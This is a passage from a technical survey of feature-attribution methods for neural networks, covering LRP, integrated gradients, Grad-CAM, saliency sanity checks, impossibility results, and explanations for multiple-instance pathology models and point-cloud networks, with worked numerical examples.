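LRP computes a relevance for every hidden unit but normally adds the units' contributions together at the inputs. Concept relevance propagation, from Achtibat and colleagues, keeps them separate. At a chosen hidden layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero, and continues the backward pass. This produces a map of the image regions that contributed to the output through that channel. In the example network, the map for h₁ is (6, −3) under the 0 rule and the map for h₂ is (2, 2). They add up to the full explanation, (8, −1), and show that the second input's −1 combines −3 through h₁ with 2 through h₂.

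Gibaru and Nyiri also asked the reverse question: which channels carry the evidence from a given part of the image? They took 200 photographs of cats and dogs and marked the head, the rest of the body and the background. With the z⁺ rule on VGG-16, the head typically covered 21% of the image but carried 42% of the class score. Half of the head's share went through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. Typically, three of the ten most important channels for the head were also among the ten most important for the body. Gibaru and Nyiri caution that these figures describe how the chosen rule divides relevance and are not a causal test of the channels.

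Someone still has to work out what the channel stands for before interpreting such a map as the map of a concept, and this is difficult when units are polysemantic. For example, the map of the unit that responded to both lipstick and wild boars might well highlight the boar in a photograph of one, but a person who had named the unit after its lipstick images would misinterpret it. The map is most useful when the highlighted location makes the channel's meaning clear.

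The maps also depend on how the layer happens to divide its information among units. Suppose that the example network had one more linear layer:

m₁ = h₁ + h₂
m₂ = h₁ − h₂
y = 2m₁ + m₂

The output is the same as before for every input, and the 0 rule still gives a total of (8, −1). But the maps for the new units are quite different from those for the old ones:

| Unit | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 6 | −3 |
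| h₂ | 2 | 2 |
| m₁ | 8 | 2 |
| m₂ | 0 | −3 |

Each pair adds up correctly, so we can't use conservation to decide which pair describes the network's concepts. One could send relevance through directions from a probe or a sparse autoencoder in the same way, by treating each direction as a unit. The maps would then depend on how well those directions were chosen, and with an autoencoder, some relevance would also go to any part of the layer it failed to reconstruct.

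## Choosing an attribution method for images, and what it assumes

LRP measures how much a pixel matters by dividing up the output score. Other methods measure how the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, if something covered it, or if the whole image faded to grey. The table shows the main alternatives, most of which Sarpong and Commey define in their survey. Here f is the score for one class, x is the image, and b is the baseline, an image that stands for "nothing there".

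| Method | Score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂x_i | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (x_i − b_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from b to x | A baseline, and typically 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A_k(p)) at position p, where α_k is the average of ∂f/∂A_k over all positions | A convolutional layer with channels A_k, and one backward pass |
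| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back | ReLU units, and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with one patch replaced) | Something to put in the patch, and one run of the network per patch |

### Where each method fails

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, so it can mislead when the score has already levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the input looks almost irrelevant. In deep networks, gradients also vary erratically, which makes the attribution maps look noisy. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the image.

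Integrated gradients solves the levelling-off problem by averaging the gradient over the whole path, which gives 0.993 in this example. Its scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness, but they depend on the baseline. In the previous section's network, where y = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), the input (2, 1) gives an output of 7. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 8 and −1, the same as under LRP's 0 rule. With a baseline of (1, 1), they are 4 and 0, because only the first input differs from the baseline and the output rises from 3 to 7.

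A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network recognises a cat by its black fur. Sarpong and Commey instead recommend a blurred image or the average training image, which for ImageNet is a uniform grey. They also report that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can change the sign of most scores.

Grad-CAM scores regions rather than pixels. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions, so each score covers a large block of the photograph. Grad-CAM also averages each channel's gradient over all positions, which can hide evidence. Suppose a channel has an activity of 2 at two positions, and the gradient is 1 on the left and −1 on the right. The average gradient is 0, so the channel adds nothing to the map, although its activity on the left raised the class score. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying activity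 and gradient at each position separately.

Guided backpropagation passes a vector g down through the layers by the rule

g_l = W_lᵀ · ReLU(M_l · g_(l+1)),

where W_l holds the weights and M_l blocks units that were inactive in the forward pass. If the example network computed 3h₁ − h₂, its gradient would be (2, −5), but guided backpropagation would give (3, −3), because it drops everything that passes through h₂. Its maps tend to outline objects clearly, but they depend surprisingly little on what the network has learned.

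Occlusion works with any model, even one whose internals are inaccessible. Like ablating hidden units, it can miss redundant evidence. If a photograph shows two cats and either is enough for the label, covering either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so both seem irrelevant. The patch can also distort the network's output, since a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the training data.

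### Testing a heatmap by removing pixels

Nobody knows what the correct heatmap for a photograph is, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. Gibaru and Nyiri used one such test, pixel flipping, blurring the most relevant patches first to see how fast the class score fell. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used a version of this test on three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each photograph with patches from a blurred copy, which removes texture but keeps the colours. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

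The score may fall simply because the altered photograph is unlike the images the network was trained on. A method called ROAR ("remove and retrain") is meant to rule this out by removing the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and training a new network on the result. If the map gave the important pixels the highest scores, the new network should be less accurate than one trained after random removal. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports that both integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal in this test.

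Guided backpropagation does well in one removal test and badly in the other. The tests measure different things, because retraining produces a different network from the one the map explained. If the dog's head is missing, the new network can learn to rely on the fur, and a dog-shaped hole might even reveal the label. Retraining is better suited to finding which pixels carry information about the label than to finding which ones a particular network used.

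### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the network instead of the image. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers makes the predictions useless, so a map that explains the predictions should change too. They randomised several image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

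The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had kept these maps identical when the early layers changed, but they confirmed that randomising the last layer does not affect the maps.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. Without the signs, the maps stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. With the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, or by the input's difference from the baseline, so part of the image appears in the map whatever the gradient is. For a white digit on a black background,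 every background pixel scores zero even if the network has learned nothing.

Adebayo and colleagues also applied an edge detector, which uses no neural network, and its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. A heatmap can therefore look convincing without containing any information about the network.

Binder and colleagues objected to using the randomisation test to rank methods. A map of pure noise is different every time, so it gets an excellent score without explaining anything, and noise raises the scores of gradient maps in the same way. Randomising layers also changes a network less than one might expect. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated with the original ones, because skip connections carry activity around the layer.

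Even without skip connections, the most active units below the random layers tend to remain the most influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula for a single random unit above them gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure when the layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomization test only to check whether a map depends on the weights at all.

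The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. Gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different for an untrained network, so both methods passed. *REPEAT* (2024) describes a newer test of whether maps are more scattered for a random network than for a trained one. Pure noise would fail this test because it is equally scattered for both.

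### Why some backward rules ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a mathematical reason why some LRP rules fail the randomisation test. Under the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative weights, every share of relevance is zero or positive. Passing relevance down a layer multiplies it by a matrix of these shares. The product of many non-negative matrices usually approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector.

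For example, suppose every layer has two units. Unit 1 sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while unit 2 sends 40% to the first and 60% to the second.

| Layers passed | All relevance starts at unit 1 | All relevance starts at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

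If the two starting units stood for "cat" and "dog", the explanations would be almost identical after five layers. Negative shares can prevent this. If unit 1 sent shares of 2 and −1, and unit 2 sent −1 and 2, the gap between the two explanations would triple at each layer. But the scores would also grow, and large positive and negative values would cancel out.

To measure the effect in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, Sixt and colleagues started with random relevance at a high layer and checked how similar the results became at lower layers. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backward rules, including the αβ rule with its usual weights. The exceptions were LRP's 0 rule and DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other.

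The methods that converged also gave almost the same map for the correct class as for a random one. Using the 0 rule in the final dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers helped only partly. In VGG-16, the later layers could then make whole regions stronger or weaker but couldn't change the details within them. The problem remained in ResNet-50, which has no stack of dense layers at the end.

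Binder and colleagues' objections do not fully answer the finding that the maps for "cat" and "dog" match. Changing the target class leaves the weights unchanged, so the behaviour that survives randomisation can't explain the match. Yet Gibaru and Nyiri found that the z⁺ rule did well at pixel flipping, which is a removal test. Both results make sense if most test photographs show a single object. A map then only has to highlight that object to do well in a removal test, even if it can't separate the evidence for two classes.

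*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) likewise argues that such maps show which input information the network used and do not score each input. A z⁺ map is therefore reasonable for locating the evidence, but not for explaining why one class scored higher than another. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as passing the randomisation test, but Sixt and colleagues' results support this only for the 0 rule.

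### An impossibility theorem

A high score for a pixel may seem to imply that increasing the pixel's value would raise the class score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference is unreliable for many methods. Their theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over combinations of the other inputs. It has four conditions:

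- The method is complete, so its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output for the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The possible models can behave in any of the ways under consideration near x and follow piecewise linear functions elsewhere, as sufficiently large ReLU networks can.
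- At least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about.

Under these conditions, no test based only on an input's score can reliably distinguish two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. In the worst case, such a test does no better than guessing, because its rate of correct detections is no higher than its rate of false alarms.

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = min(1.5x, 2 − x) both equal 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness gives the input x = 1 a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, f is rising and g is falling. The score depends on the total change from the baseline, whereas the user wants to know the slope at x = 1.

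Attribution methods might do better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and checked whether the scores predicted what happened when an input changed by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments were a harder test than normal use, though, because they scored individual pixels, while people usually read a heatmap by region.

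Several options remain despite the theorem. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and the usual methods all work for linear models. For larger changes, one can run the model many times on altered inputs. For example, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a classifier's reaction to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but this approach directly tests whether the classifier reacts.

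The theorem concerns what one can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods, which is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. It doesn't directly cover LRP, whose relevances add up to the output rather than to a difference from one baseline. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate limit, which is that no complete ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be both faithful and stable. Neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated, so the exact order of pixels in a heatmap deserves little weight.

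### Matching the method to the question

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared methods on a network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. They derived reference explanations from the equations. Gradients, methods with a chosen baseline, and methods such as LRP measured different things instead of approximating one true explanation. The network's explanations were sometimes furthest from the references where its forecasts were best, so accurate forecasts don't guarantee that the network has learned the right relationships.

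The choice of method should therefore depend on the question. Gradients suit questions about small changes, and occlusion suits those about removing a region. Integrated gradients is appropriate when there is a meaningful image to compare with, and Grad-CAM when a rough location is enough. LRP is useful for following a score through the hidden units. Guided backpropagation is hard to recommend for explaining a choice between classes, because the last layer has little influence on its maps.

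Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline and other settings. Their ten-item checklist asks researchers to report:

1. the model and the exact score explained
2. what counts as one input, and any processing of the map for display
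3. the baseline
4. how the method removes or alters inputs
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which mathematical properties the method has
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. the result of a randomisation test
9. measures of faithfulness and stability
10. known failures that apply to the case

### What an image supplies

The methods and tests above rely on four things that images have and that sets and graphs often lack. One is fixed coordinates. If every X-ray has the same alignment, one can average their heatmaps and find that a classifier repeatedly relies on the corner with the hospital's label. Sets and graphs have no such coordinates. Point 17 may be on a chair's leg in one laser scan and on its back in the next, so an average score for point 17 would be meaningless. The numbering of atoms in a molecule is just as arbitrary.

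Images also have usable baselines. Blur and grey are imperfect, but they remove detail and still leave an image the network can process. In a set, replacing an element with zero is not the same as removing it. In the variance example from the first section, deleting the element 0 changed the output, but replacing it with a baseline of 0 would change nothing. In a graph, deleting an atom also removes its bonds and may leave a molecule that could not exist.

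Scoring regions one at a time makes sense for images because a part often keeps its meaning by itself. A dog's ear is still recognisable when the rest of the dog is hidden. In a graph, the meaning may lie entirely in how the parts connect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a molecule contains a ring of six atoms and 0 if it doesn't. Removing any bond of the ring lowers the output by 1, so all six bonds get a score of 1, but the scores don't show that the bonds matter only together. Sets have the same problem when the output depends on a relation between elements, as the variance does.

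Most people can see whether a heatmap highlights the dog or the grass behind it. They can also recognise a chair in a point cloud, and a chemist can often judge a molecule, but it is much harder to tell by eye whether a map has picked out the right particles in a jet or the right accounts in a social network. The edge detector's convincing maps show that this judgement is unreliable even for images. Researchers also seldom test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimated from a keyword search that only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI provide evidence from a human evaluation.

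*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers on explanation methods, found that images made up the majority of inputs for heatmaps. That images are so convenient in these ways probably helps explain this. Across all types of explanation, the most common inputs were images, text and tables. Tables were more common than images in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), which counted 35 studies that used tables, 27 images, 12 time series, 8 video, 7 graphs, 4 text and 1 audio. It had no separate category for sets.

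## Explaining a set model

A set model such as Deep Sets computes a vector for each element, pools the vectors into one, and computes the output from the pooled vector. The stages before and after pooling are ordinary networks, so attribution methods for images work on them without changes. Pooling merges the elements, so a method has to divide the credit among them at that step.

### How relevance passes through pooling

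Suppose element k has activity z_k in one channel. The table shows the share of the pooled channel's relevance that element k receives under the LRP-0 rule, which divides relevance in proportion to contributions.

| Pooling | Pooled activity | Share of element k |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ z_i | z_k / Σ z_i |
| Mean | (Σ z_i) / n | z_k / Σ z_i |
| Maximum | max z_i | 1 if z_k is the largest, otherwise 0 |
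| Attention | Σ p_i·z_i | p_k·z_k / Σ p_i·z_i |

Attention pooling is a weighted average, with weights p_i that the model computes from the elements. LRP can treat these weights as constants, as in a transformer.

Sum and mean pooling divide relevance among elements in the same proportions, because dividing every contribution by n leaves the shares unchanged. But removing an element affects their outputs differently. If two elements have activities of 6 and 2, their mean is 4, and LRP assigns them relevances of 3 and 1. Removing the second element raises the mean to 6, even though that element's relevance was positive. With sum pooling, removing it lowers the output by 2, which equals its relevance.

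Relevance also depends on where zero lies on the scale. The variance model from the first section computed the variance of {0, 3, 6} as 45/3 − (9/3)², or 15 − 9. If LRP treats the count of 3 as a constant, it divides the 15 in proportion to the elements' squares and the −9 in proportion to their values, so the elements receive 0, 0 and 6. Adding 10 to every element leaves the variance at 6 but changes the relevances to −10, 0 and 16. A more natural method would divide the variance in proportion to each element's squared distance from the mean, which gives 3, 0 and 3 in both cases. All of these relevances add up to 6, so conservation can't be used to choose between the methods.

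Two models can compute the same function and still differ in which elements receive relevance. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, proved that a sum-pooling model built from continuous functions needs at least M pooled channels to represent every continuous function of M numbers. Their proof shows that if such a model computes the maximum, its pooled vector must determine the whole set. For example, if two numbers have a sum of 3 and a sum of squares of 5, the larger must be 2 and the smaller must be 1. Relevance can therefore reach both numbers in this model, whereas with max pooling the smaller number gets none.

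### When both elements are needed, and when either is enough

Attribution methods can disagree completely even about a set of two elements. For example, suppose one model outputs ReLU(a + b − 1) and another outputs max(a, b), where an absent element counts as 0. If a = b = 1, both models output 1.

| Score | Question it answers | ReLU(a + b − 1) | max(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element alone | What is the output for this element by itself? | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
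| Leaving one out | How much does the output fall without this element? | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | How much does this element add on average, over every order in which the elements could arrive? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LRP, with the bias left out of the denominator | How much of the output does the rule trace back to this element? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 |

The first model needs both elements, so removing either one reduces the output to zero. In the second model either element is enough, so removing one doesn't change the output. The same problem occurs when covering one of two cats in a photograph.

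Each element has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models. In the first model, the element added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1. In the second, the element added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 in both cases, so Shapley values don't show whether the model needs both elements or just one. Scoring each element alone, and then scoring the set without it, does show this. Each of these scores takes one run of the model per element, while exact Shapley values require a run for every subset, which is more than a billion runs for a set of 30 elements.

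The LRP scores for the first model depend on whether the denominator includes the bias of −1. If it does, each element receives 1 and the bias receives −1, so the elements' scores match their leave-one-out scores. Otherwise, each element receives 0.5, which is also its Shapley value.

When two elements tie for the maximum, backpropagation may credit only one of them, such as the first in the list. Swapping them would then move all the credit to the other, although the output doesn't depend on the order. If the programmer instead writes the maximum as (a + b + |a − b|)/2, LRP gives 0.5 to each.

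### One label for a whole bag

Multiple instance learning (MIL) trains a set model on bags of instances, with one label for each bag. It is common in digital pathology, where the image of a microscope slide can contain billions of pixels. Software cuts the image into thousands of small patches, and the model learns to predict a property of the whole slide, such as whether it contains a tumour, without needing labels for individual patches.

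The traditional assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, so the bag's label is the maximum of its instance labels. In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too simple for many medical questions, because a patch may be ambiguous without its surroundings and a slide may contain evidence both for and against a diagnosis. They therefore propose that an explanation should give each patch a positive or negative score that can depend on the rest of the bag.

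They studied two common models. Attention MIL (AttnMIL) takes a weighted average of the patches' feature vectors, and TransMIL first uses a transformer to pass information between patches. Researchers usually explain such models by showing the attention weights as a heatmap. But these weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Suppose two patches have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and would contribute −1 and 3 to the class score at full weight. The score is −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6. The first patch ranks higher on the heatmap, although it lowers the class score.

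Hense and colleagues' method, xMIL-LRP, gives these patches −0.6 and 1.2. It passes the class score back through the prediction head with the ε rule and through the attention layers with the attention weights held fixed. It then sums the relevance of each patch's features to get that patch's score. The patch scores add up to the class score as long as the bias is left out of the denominator. Since a separate, pretrained network computes the features, the backward pass can stop at the features unless one also wants a pixel-level map of each patch.

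### Tests on digits and tissue

Hense and colleagues first tested the method on bags of 30 handwritten digits from MNIST, where they knew which digits should matter. There were three tasks:

- **4-Bags:** say whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither.
- **Pos-Neg:** say whether the bag contains more different digits from {4, 6, 8} than from {5, 7, 9}.
- **Adjacent Pairs:** say whether the bag contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4.

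Each model was trained 30 times. An explanation scored 1 if it ranked all the supporting digits highest and all the opposing digits lowest. The table gives the average scores for TransMIL.

| Method | 4-Bags | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| xMIL-LRP | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Single instance | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
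| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The single-instance method scores an instance by running the model on a bag containing only that instance and taking the output. It nearly matched LRP on Pos-Neg, where each digit always counts for the same side. It did worse on Adjacent Pairs, where a 3 matters only if the bag also contains a 2 or a 4. LRP also did best for the AttnMIL model, except on Pos-Neg, where it scored 0.91 and integrated gradients scored 0.93.

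These scores compare the explanations with the true rule, which the model may not have learned perfectly. TransMIL's AUC on Adjacent Pairs was 0.92, so a faithful explanation of its mistakes would have scored lower. The test didn't include the leave-one-out method, which would probably do badly because a typical bag holds about six copies of each digit it contains, and removing one copy leaves the correct label unchanged.

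Another option is a model that adds up one score per instance to get its output, so the scores themselves are the explanation. This additive model reached an AUC of only 0.77 on Adjacent Pairs, compared with 0.88 for AttnMIL.

Nobody knows the correct relevance scores for real tissue, so Hense and colleagues used a removal test. They removed the patches in steps of 1%, starting with the most relevant, and averaged the class score over all the steps. A lower average is better. The hardest task was to predict from a slide of a lung tumour whether the gene TP53 had mutated. With TransMIL, the average was 0.24 for LRP, 0.64 for attention and 0.73 for single instances. Integrated gradients did worse than random scores, at 0.99 compared with 0.94. LRP had the best average in all eight combinations of dataset and model, though its lead was sometimes small, as on TP53 with AttnMIL, where it averaged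 0.31 and single instances averaged 0.34.

### A broader benchmark

In March 2026, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues compared six methods in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, using ten datasets with classification, regression and survival prediction tasks. They tested each dataset with two feature extractors and three kinds of model, which gave 60 settings. The third kind, MambaMIL, processes the patches as a sequence before pooling them.

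Explaining a regression model requires a reference value, because a patch can only be evidence that the score is above or below that value. For example, a model for a measure of faulty DNA repair was trained to predict the difference between the score and the clinical cutoff of 42.

They then removed patches in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves. For each slide, they ranked the six methods and a random map from 1 (best) to 7. Single instances had an average rank of 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention, gradient times input and squared gradients averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and attention maps were often hardly better than random.

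LRP was the best method for transformers, while single-instance scoring was best for AttnMIL and MambaMIL. Single-instance scoring runs the model on one patch at a time, so it can't capture how patches affect one another, which may explain why it did worse on transformers. But MambaMIL also mixes information between patches, so this can't be the whole explanation. LRP also distinguishes irrelevant patches from those that count against the prediction, which single-instance scoring often doesn't.

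Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removal tests are more reliable for bags than for images. A bag can have any number of patches, so a smaller bag is still a normal input and the removed patches don't need to be replaced. This advantage is real but limited. Hense and colleagues found a slide for which TransMIL's output was close to 0, although each patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own. The model had been trained on bags of 2,048 patches, and its output for a bag of one seems to have meant little. The baseline problem also returns at the end of the test, when no patches are left and the model receives an array of zeros.

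In a small part of the benchmark that used biological measurements, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained a transformer to predict how active a gene was in a region of up to 100 patches. They then checked whether the patch scores matched the activity measured at each location on slides from four breast cancers. For the gene FASN, the correlations for LRP, integrated gradients and single instances were between 0.54 and 0.78 on three slides. On the fourth, the correlation for LRP was lower than the moderate correlations for the other two methods. Results for a second gene, ERBB2, ranged from about 0.15 to 0.64. Attention was consistently worse for both genes. A good match shows that the model found the right tissue, but a poor match could result from a problem with either the model or the explanation.

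They also used LRP to look for different strategies in a model that predicts whether a head and neck tumour involves human papillomavirus (HPV). In one group of HPV-positive slides, the most relevant patches contained many inflammatory cells outside the tumour. Every slide in this group came from the tonsil, a common site for HPV-related tumours, so the model may have learned to recognise the tonsil instead of the infection.

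### Testing rules instead of scoring elements

Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show whether a prediction requires two kinds of tissue together or whether either one is enough. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) test such rules in *Symb-xMIL*. They sort the instances into a few concepts, such as tumour and normal tissue. For every combination of concepts, they run the model on only the instances in those concepts. They then correlate the model's outputs with those each candidate rule would give.

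For the two small models above, the combinations are neither element, a alone, b alone, and both. In that order, ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 0, 0, 0, 1 and max(a, b) outputs 0, 1, 1, 1. The rule "a and b" has a correlation of 1 with the first model and 0.33 with the second, while the rule "a or b" has a correlation of 0.33 with the first and 1 with the second. The method can therefore distinguish two models that have the same Shapley values.

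Luo and colleagues trained three transformers on bags of digits, each with a different rule: "4 and 7", "4 or 7", and "if 4, then 7". They compared 39 candidate rules, and the correct one had the highest average correlation each time, between 0.95 and 0.99. The runners-up scored between 0.68 and 0.78. An earlier method, Symbolic XAI, found only the "if" rule.

Luo and colleagues also applied the method to a tumour detector with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.995. They divided the patches into tumour, normal and mixed, and grouped the 160 slides with tumours by the rules that fitted best. In the largest group, of 68 slides, the main rule was "mixed or tumour", as hoped. But another group followed "normal or mixed", which suggested that the model was treating some healthy tissue as evidence of cancer. To check this, they inserted normal patches from those slides into slides without tumours, and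 the prediction changed to "tumour" in 21 of 25 cases.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the rules because it shows that the patches can change the prediction, although it doesn't identify what in them is responsible. With three concepts, each correlation is computed from only eight combinations, so the best of 39 rules could fit fairly well by chance. The number of combinations also doubles with each added concept, and someone has to choose and label the concepts first.

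### Tests by other groups

The same group in Berlin produced xMIL-LRP, the benchmark and Symb-xMIL. Two of the benchmark's authors co-founded Aignostics, a pathology AI company, and a third works there. The benchmark nevertheless ranked single instances ahead of the group's own method overall, which makes it more credible. All three projects used images of digits or tissue, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of sets.

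In *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) also question whether attention weights are valid explanations, and propose training the model so that its attention has more effect on the prediction. In their tests, dropping the patches with the most attention reduced the new model's confidence more than a standard attention model's.

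*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) also provides independent evidence that integrated gradients can fail on slides. With CLAM, an attention-based model, integrated gradients scored 0.16 for lung adenocarcinoma, compared with 0.15 for random scores, and 0.40 for lung squamous cell carcinoma, compared with 0.20. Hense and colleagues had also found it no better than random on lung cancer types with TransMIL, so its third place in the later benchmark may not carry over to other models.

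Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, tested a removal method that saves computation by starting with large regions. The method divides a slide into 16 squares and removes them one at a time. It then quarters the squares whose removal lowers the score most, and repeats the process until it reaches single patches. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss redundant evidence, because removing one region may barely change the score if another region contains the same evidence.

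The method needed a median of 176 runs per slide, and its scores separated tumour patches from the rest with an AUC of 0.949. Occlusion, which also covers one region at a time but does not search in stages, reached 0.625. This low score may be due to redundancy or to regions that were too coarse. Danese and colleagues compared 13 methods that alter the input, but they did not include LRP. Their test also measured whether the scores found the tumour, which may not be what the model used.

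### Point clouds

A point cloud is a set of points, and its best-known model, *PointNet*, shows how max pooling affects an explanation. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) proved that the network's output depends on at most K points, where K is the number of pooled channels. These critical points are the ones with the highest activity in at least one channel. Removing any other point doesn't change the output, and neither does adding points whose activity doesn't exceed the maximum in any channel.

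Suppose three points have the vectors (3, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The max-pooled vector is (3, 2), so the first two points are critical and the third is not. But if we remove the first point, the pooled vector becomes (2, 2), and the third point becomes critical. A point that doesn't influence the current output may therefore replace one that does.

This happens with real objects too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations* (2022) describes a heatmap that at first highlighted only one leg of an object. As the researchers dropped the least relevant points and recomputed the map, other parts gained relevance. By the time they had dropped 75% of the points, all four legs stood out. Someone who looked only at the first map might have concluded that the network ignored the other three legs.

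Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, showed that when a PointNet with F pooled channels is given a cloud of N > F points, at least N − F of the points have a gradient of exactly zero, so gradients can't rank them. They instead score each point by adding up its absolute activities just before pooling. This credits a point for what it could contribute, even if another point currently has a larger activity.

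To test this, they removed between 10% and 90% of the points from 2,468 objects, starting with the highest-scoring points, and measured the classifier's accuracy, where lower is better.

| Method | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Size of activities before pooling | 39.2 | 41.1 |
| LIME, slower setting | 50.7 | 34.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 59.5 | 41.4 |
| Gradient | 62.0 | 50.6 |
| Critical points | 64.1 | 51.7 |
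| Random order | 68.7 | 55.6 |

LIME did better than Levi and Gilboa's method on DGCNN, which combines information from neighbouring points before pooling. But LIME took 50 seconds per object, while their method took a few thousandths of a millisecond once the network had computed its activities.

Their score is seriously limited as an explanation because it doesn't use anything above the pooling layer. It gives the same map for "chair" as for "table", and randomising the whole classifier after pooling would leave the map unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test would therefore count against it, despite its good results in the removal test. The z⁺ rule has a similar weakness on photographs.

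Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, took the class into account and also found a baseline for a point. Deleting a point is an abrupt change with no gradient, so they imagined moving it gradually to the centre of the object, where there are usually no points and so little information about shape. If r is a point's distance from the centre and L is the classification error, the score is

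s = −(∂L/∂r)·r^(1+α).

They set α to 1. A high score means that moving the point inwards would increase the error. To check the baseline, they took thousands of clouds of 1,024 points and made two versions of each, one with 100 points deleted and one with those points moved to the centre. PointNet gave the same answer for both versions more than 95% of the time.

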